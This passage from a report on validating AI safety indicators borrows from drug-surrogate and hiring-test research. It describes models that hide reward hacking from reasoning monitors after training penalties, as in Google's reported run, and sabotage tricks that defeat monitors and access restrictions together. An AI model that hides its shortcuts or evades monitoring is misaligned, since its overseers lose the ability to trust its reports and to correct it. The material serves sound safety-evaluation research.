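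A single trial can rarely establish the fourth condition, that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome once researchers account for the surrogate. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives a lack of statistical power as one reason, since a small study can't show that no effect remains. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the conditions do not guarantee a causal link, because they ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. It warns of a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is positively correlated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. Manyara and colleagues consider the criteria important as concepts but of limited practical use.

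### Correlating the effects of interventions

Statisticians later turned to collections of trials and asked for a strong relationship at two levels. At the level of individuals, patients with a better surrogate should have better outcomes, after allowing for the treatment they received. At the level of trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more should improve the outcome more. If $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial *i* and $\beta_i$ its effect on the outcome, the trial-level relationship in its simplest form is

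$$\beta_i=a+b\,\alpha_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

Weir and Taylor quote British guidance that an association among patients is not sufficient on its own, particularly if it comes from a single trial. A German institute has proposed cut-offs for how strong the relationships should be, though Weir and Taylor think context must matter too. They also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify expecting any improvement in the outcome.

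For AI, an intervention is a deliberate change to a model's training, instructions or tools, and a trial compares the model with and without that change. Trial-level evidence shows whether interventions that improve the indicator also reduce the failure. Most correlations that developers cite are across models or sessions, so they are only individual-level evidence. Schultzberg's rule for updates comes much closer to trial-level evidence, because it requires past changes in a test score to have predicted past changes in the outcome.

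In this invented example, the lab has tried six interventions on one model:

| Intervention | Change in suspicion score | Change in forbidden actions per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| More varied safety training | −10 | −8 |
| Filtering the training data | −8 | −7 |
| Clearer instructions | −6 | −5 |
| Fewer tools | −4 | −4 |
| Choosing the lowest-scoring of 5,000 versions | −20 | −1 |
| Training against the monitor | −30 | +2 |

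The two changes correlate at 0.99 across the first four interventions but at −0.83 across all six. The monitor would be a good guide to ordinary safety work and a terrible one to interventions that act on the monitor itself. A lab therefore needs evidence about the type of intervention it intends to use. It should also report the sign of the relationship as well as $R^2$, because the $R^2$ of 0.69 for all six looks respectable even though the correlation is negative.

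Such evidence is hard to gather because each intervention supplies only one data point. If ten independent interventions gave a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.92. But even one careful comparison can expose a bad surrogate, as the arrhythmia trial did.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google published a comparison of this kind in October 2026. The indicator was how openly a model's written reasoning discussed reward hacking, or getting a high score in training through a shortcut the designers didn't intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

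Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking much less. Suppose it took shortcuts in 10% of attempts at the start, and that the 26% increase in signs of hacking reflects an equal increase in hacks. Silent hacks would then have risen from 1.1% of all attempts to 4.6%. Among attempts whose reasoning mentioned no hack, the share that contained one would have risen about fourfold, from 1.2% to 5.0%. Prentice's fourth condition rules out such a change in risk when the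 indicator's reading is the same.

On the same assumptions, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop in hacking terms must therefore have had another cause, perhaps that the model used fewer such words each time. So a monitor that looked for any mention of a hack would have degraded less than one that counted words, but the share of hacks it caught would still have fallen from 89% to 64%.

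The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training probably favoured the second because it kept the reward from the shortcut. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If developers applied it to both an indicator and a failure, they might be able to see the correlation between them weaken during training.

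### From model organisms to ordinary models

The flaw planted in a model organism may differ from one that arises by accident. Researchers often add it late, by briefly training the model on a narrow set of examples, so a probe could learn to detect traces of that training instead of the flaw. They can check by training control models the same way on a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb. If a probe separates the flawed organisms from untouched models with an AUROC of 0.95, but from the controls with only 0.55, it is mostly detecting the training.

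Accidental flaws have also survived whatever checks the developer ran. If those checks included the indicator, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones it misses. Testing the indicator on organisms that haven't been filtered this way will make it look better than it is. A tougher test would be to train the organisms further until they score well on the indicator, then check whether it still detects the flaw. The complexity of the planted behaviour can also create a correlation by itself, as the Pando organisms showed.

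Ordinary models can provide some of the evidence. If a detector flags only 3% of them and most of them lack the flaw, its false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. Its detection rate is much harder to check, since nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden flaws. The closest substitute is a model with a documented failure that nobody planted, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. If a detector works on organisms made by several methods, including a method not used to develop it, and also finds a few accidental flaws, there is reasonable evidence that it transfers. A detector that has only succeeded on a single family of organisms should count as promising but unvalidated.

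Negative results don't automatically transfer either. The arrhythmia trial enrolled people who had recently had heart attacks. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors went too far when they applied the trial's warning to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Likewise, a detector that fails on one kind of organism could still work on ordinary models, though its developer would have to demonstrate that.

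### What a new generation calls for

A new model generation usually changes the training data, the training methods and the model's abilities at once, and some of these changes can undermine an indicator before anyone can measure them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. A monitor of written reasoning depends on models being unable to do this well, so its success on earlier models would have been a poor guide to how it would perform on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

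How much validation the lab should repeat depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What the lab should redo |
|---|---|
| Users or tasks | Reweight the old results to the new mix and check the forecast on a sample |
| Instructions, tools or fine-tuning | Measure indicator and failure again on the changed system, and reset the threshold |
| Model generation | Repeat the validation, including the controls for difficulty and capability |
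| The lab trained on the indicator | Set the old coefficient aside and test whether the failure itself became rarer |

A first check on a new model can be small. Suppose the old regression line predicts misbehaviour in 2% of the new model's sessions. In 1,000 independent sessions, the lab should find about 20 cases, and any count from 12 to 28 would be compatible with the forecast. If the true rate had doubled to 4%, the count would almost always fall outside that range. With only 100 sessions, the lab would notice the doubling about one time in five. The check covers only one model, so it can show that the forecast is wrong for that model, but not that the correlation still holds across the new generation.

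The sample has to include sessions that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers read only flagged sessions, they will see false alarms but no misses, and misses are what increased in Google's run. Manyara and colleagues similarly advise trial teams that rely on a surrogate to consider collecting data on the true outcome too, even if the trial is too small to settle the question. If a lab stops counting failures once it has a convenient indicator, it loses its means of finding out that the indicator has stopped working.

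### Keeping an indicator out of training

If training on an indicator makes it less reliable, an indicator that nobody trains on should stay valid for longer. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. In Google's report, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout a comparable run in which the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the drop in the first run.

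The evidence is thin because it compares two small runs and covers one period of training, not several generations of models. A constant rate of mentions also doesn't prove that the mentions still tracked the hacks. Keeping an indicator out of training doesn't prevent ordinary drift.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the rule should be absolute. Adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the training reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents, as long as the optimisation was light. thezvi emphasises another finding from the same work, that models learn to hide their intent under enough optimisation pressure. Light training on an indicator may therefore be worthwhile, but the developer needs some other measurement to tell when it has gone too far, because the indicator will keep improving after that point.

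An indicator can also lose its value through release decisions alone. Suppose 20% of candidate models have a serious flaw, and a test catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of the rest. If the lab discards every model that fails and starts again, 2.6% of the models it releases will be flawed. Now suppose the lab instead patches each failed model and retests it. The patches can change the test result but don't fix the flaw, so a flawed model has an independent 10% chance of passing each time. With up to five attempts per model, 9.3% of released models will be flawed. With unlimited attempts, 20% will be flawed, the same as with no test.

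Keeping test questions secret reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that developers can overfit to a hidden test by submitting many times, because each score reveals a little information. It recommends refreshing the tasks and adding noise to the feedback. A lab could also use one indicator for routine decisions and keep another for occasional audits, recording every time someone uses the audit indicator to change or reject a model.

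## What standards exist, and can other evidence replace a correlation?

Employers, drug regulators and medical researchers have had to decide how much evidence a predictor needs before anyone acts on it. AI developers can borrow a lot from them, but a lab worried about a catastrophe can't count the outcomes it wants to predict the way these fields usually can.

### Rules in other fields

The main American guide to employment testing is *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). SIOP wrote this edition to be consistent with the 2014 Standards, so an employer needs much the same evidence under both. There is no minimum correlation, and an employer may not need a correlation at all if the test is a sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. The Standards call for more care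 when a test has greater consequences for the people who take it, but leave the details to professional judgement.

Drug regulators judge the evidence for a biomarker in relation to a particular use. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as blood pressure, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can "qualify" one so that any drug developer may rely on it. Under FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), applicants first state the "context of use", which covers what the biomarker is for, in which patients and at what stage of drug development. They then describe the benefits of using it and the harm that would result if it failed to predict what it should. The FDA tolerates more uncertainty if the benefits far outweigh the risks, or if something else would limit the harm. For instance, relying on a marker of early drug toxicity is less risky if doctors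 also continue their existing safety checks.

In its biomarker guidance, the FDA separates analytical validation, which establishes that a measurement is accurate and reproducible, from clinical validation, which establishes that it relates to the outcome closely enough for the stated use. Most of the interpretability scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied would probably fail at the analytical stage. For clinical validation, the FDA wants several independent sources of data but sets no numerical threshold. It considers the strongest evidence to be prospective studies designed to test the association. Applicants should also describe the biomarker's causal role in the disease, including what is unknown about it. The FDA still lists the guidance as a draft, and it is not binding.

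The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026) is more explicit about stakes. Applicants estimate how much weight a decision would place on the new method, given everything else the regulator knows, and how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk and the impact, the stronger the evidence must be. The agency always prefers prospective validation and requires it for some methods, such as those that use AI. It requires the most evidence for a biomarker meant to replace the real outcome in a trial, usually from several trials of different treatments. Applicants need a new opinion from the agency to use a qualified method for a new purpose.

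The agency also advises applicants to begin with a narrow, low-impact use and widen it as data accumulate. A lab that followed this advice would first use its score to choose which models get extra testing. It would use the score in release decisions only after the forecasts had remained accurate for a while.

By July 2025, only 8 of the 61 programmes that had entered the FDA's biomarker qualification process had achieved qualification, according to *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that works with drug companies. The group partly blames slow reviews and unclear expectations. Developers can instead seek acceptance of a biomarker for a single drug, so the qualification rate is a poor measure of how many biomarkers work.

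For clinical prediction models, which combine several measurements to estimate a patient's risk, researchers have agreed on rules for reporting. The 2024 *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced a 2015 checklist, has 27 items that apply to both regression and machine learning. For example, researchers should explain how they chose any thresholds and identify differences between the data used to build a model and the data used to test it. The checklist is the same length whatever the stakes. A useless model can satisfy every item if its developers report it honestly, but readers can then see that it is useless. AI benchmarks often fall short of even this reporting standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

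### How well hiring tests predict

For more than two decades, psychologists relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter for estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed.

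| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centres | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Even the new figures include a correction for noise in the criterion, typically a supervisor's rating, so the raw correlations are lower still.

Most of the reduction comes from undoing corrections for range restriction. In the older data on structured interviews, the average raw correlation was 0.28. Correcting for noisy ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The second correction requires the spread of scores among all applicants, but only 14 of the 245 interview studies reported it. The analysts applied the average from those 14 to the rest.

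Sackett and colleagues argue that studies reporting the spread of applicants' test scores are unrepresentative, because the employer may have hired on the test being studied. If it hired the top half, the spread among those hired is only 60% of the applicants' spread, which calls for a large correction to the correlation. Most validation studies test current staff, whom the employer chose in some other way. If that method correlates at 0.5 with the test and the employer again hired the top half, the spread is still about 92% of the applicants'. The correction should then be less than 10%, rather than the 67% based on the applicant study.

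Sackett and colleagues left out the correction for range restriction where they could not justify it. Some researchers objected that this goes too far. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett's team replied that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information is available, and that omitting the correction usually makes the estimate only slightly too low. The dispute affects cognitive ability tests most, because the estimate for those tests fell furthest.

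Some of the new averages are also less certain than they look. The 0.31 for integrity tests combines two large meta-analyses with estimates of 0.44 and 0.18, and Sackett and colleagues report that nobody has been able to explain the difference. A lab should expect estimates for safety indicators to be at least as uncertain, because they rest on far fewer studies. To correct for range restriction, the lab needs to know the spread of scores among its own candidate models.

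### Why 0.42 is enough for hiring

An employer benefits when the people hired perform better on average. If $\bar z$ is their average score, in standard deviations above the applicants' average, they are expected to perform $r\bar z$ standard deviations better than people hired at random. The best-scoring 10% of applicants have a $\bar z$ of about 1.75, so with a correlation of $r = 0.42$ their expected advantage is 0.74 standard deviations. Over a hundred hires that is worth a lot of money, and the employer can usually survive the bad hires.

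The same interview would be a poor safeguard against the worst applicants. If the data are bell-shaped and the employer rejects only the lowest-scoring 10%, the employer lets through about 72% of the applicants who are actually in the worst 10%. This doesn't matter much for most jobs, but it would if one bad hire could destroy the company.

A modest indicator can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing one, and screening with the indicator cuts this to 0.7%. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 18% to 13%. The lab should use such an indicator, but a 13% chance of catastrophe is too high to call the releases safe.

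### Proposals for AI evaluations

Regulators ask for more evidence when a mistake would be costly. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, ask for more when the claim goes further beyond what somebody has measured. A developer should first decide whether the claim is about something directly observable, such as deleted files, or about an abstract trait, such as honesty. It should then ask whether the test measured that very thing or something else. Applied to the lab's score, the framework gives roughly this:

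| The lab's claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model will rarely break rules in new scenarios like these | The scenarios cover the relevant rules, and the result holds for new scenarios and conditions |
| It will rarely delete files without permission in real use | All of the above, and the score predicts such deletions |
| It respects its users' wishes | All of the above, and the score fits a theory of this trait, agrees with other measures of it and differs from measures of capability |

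The last claim is the hardest to support. Psychologists would want a map of how the trait relates to other traits and to observable behaviour, which they call a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this missing from AI evaluation. They also stress that a test which can't support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. Their scale doesn't replace the regulators', because a mistake could be disastrous even when the claim is very close to the measurement, such as the claim that a model can't answer a certain set of questions about pathogens.

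Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit them to outside experts. For an existing model, the developer has to assume that its evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that their test tasks are a good guide to the dangerous tasks, and that they have brought out the model's full abilities. For forecasts about future models, the developer must also assume that any precursor ability is necessary for the dangerous one and appears early enough for evaluators to notice it and stop.

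Requiring that a model must be able to do the test task before it can do the dangerous task is stricter than requiring the two abilities to correlate. Suppose 10 of 20 models can do both tasks, 9 can do neither, and one can do only the dangerous task. The correlation is 0.90, but skipping further checks on models that fail the test task would miss the one that can do the dangerous task. Apollo's hardest precursor tests had this sort of weakness, since very capable models sometimes scored zero on them.

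Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators can look for whatever a malicious person would find. They see no clear way to do so for AI systems that act on their own, which might cause harm in ways no human would think of. They would halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. Taken literally, that would stop much of today's frontier development, since by their own account many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified. People who think the danger is remote will see this as a flaw in the proposal, while Barnett and Thiergart see the lack of justification as the problem. Their request for a published list doesn't depend on who is right.

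Apollo's advice to test for the dangerous ability directly is more practical, and Salaudeen and colleagues also regard direct measurement as the ideal. Direct testing removes the need to show that the precursor predicts the ability. But the developer must still show that behaviour in the test carries over to real use, and by the time a direct test is positive, the model already has the ability.

### Does a test have to measure a cause?

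In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. The HarmBench audit starts from this definition, which no correlation can satisfy by itself. For example, a bathroom scale's readings correlate with people's height, but the scale responds to weight, so losing 20 kilograms lowers the reading without changing height. Similarly, a probe's scores could correlate with lying while the probe responds to something else, such as hesitant wording.

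Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen took a more practical view in 2007, which Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow. They want the evidence to fit the test's purpose. If a model's accuracy on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicts its accuracy on textbook linear algebra, then the Olympiad accuracy is valid for that prediction, even if researchers can't agree on what "mathematical reasoning" is. The FDA falls somewhere in between, since it asks about a biomarker's causal role but accepts an incomplete answer.

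Part of this dispute is about the word "validity". Borsboom's definition concerns measurement, but a forecast can be useful without measuring the attribute it is named after. A lab that only wants to know which sessions to read first doesn't need to know why its monitor works. The reason becomes important when conditions change. For example, a bathroom scale predicts height tolerably well until many people go on a diet, and someone who knows that the scale responds to weight can anticipate the failure. A lab that knows only the old correlation will discover a similar failure in its monitor only after making mistakes.

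Severe failures are a problem for both views. If no model has ever caused a catastrophe, there is no correlation to compute, so defenders of predictive validation have to use a milder failure and argue that it resembles the severe one. The causal view has an advantage because researchers can change an attribute in a model organism and check whether the indicator changes with it, without waiting for a disaster. But even if they prove that a probe measures a tendency to deceive, they still don't know how often that tendency leads to serious harm, which is what a release decision depends on.

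### When failures are too rare to count

A developer might earn trust by building a record of accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that no such record existed, and that there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous. OpenAI has since started a record with its forecasts of misbehaviour, but it doesn't cover the rarest failures. For those, developers need evidence they can collect without waiting for failures to happen.

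Experiments can provide some of the evidence by making failures common. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and a lab wants to know whether a new training method halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in real use, the lab would need about 470,000 sessions with each version of the model. If it can build a harmless environment in which the old version fails 40% of the time, about 80 sessions with each version are enough to detect a fall to 20%. Random assignment also deals with confounders such as task difficulty. However, the result applies to real use only if failures there have the same causes as failures in the environment. The experiment can't test whether they do, and this is hardest to determine for the worst failures.

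If researchers could identify the computation that leads a model to sabotage its work, they could look for it in a model that had never sabotaged anything. But a plausible mechanism isn't enough, since the arrhythmia drugs suppressed premature heartbeats and still raised the death rate. To rule out a failure, researchers would need to know every route that leads to it, which is far more than they have shown for any frontier model. Partial knowledge can still suggest where to look and what to test. Indicators based on a model's mechanisms also need validation, and Ulurmak and Kurban call for researchers to do this before anyone treats them as safety metrics.

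Engineers in other industries often combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It breaks a claim that nobody can test directly into smaller ones. Suppose a coding agent could do serious harm only if it attempts sabotage, its monitor misses the attempt and the restrictions on its access fail. If it attempts sabotage in 1 of 1,000 sessions, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 50 and the restrictions fail 1 time in 20, the rate of serious harm is

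$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{20}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Showing this directly would take about three million sessions without an incident. The lab can estimate the last two figures from several hundred staged attempts. The lab still relies on ordinary validation, because the monitor's miss rate measures how well an indicator detects its criterion. But it can now study failures it can produce on purpose.

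The multiplication assumes that the monitor and the restrictions fail independently. If 1 sabotage attempt in 100 uses a trick that defeats both, the rate of serious harm is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the estimate, even though the figure for each safeguard is correct. A very capable model might look for such a trick. Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, the lab would have to list independence among its assumptions and defend it. Testing each safeguard separately can't show that they fail independently, so the lab would have to stage attempts against both at once, using the most capable attackers it can find.
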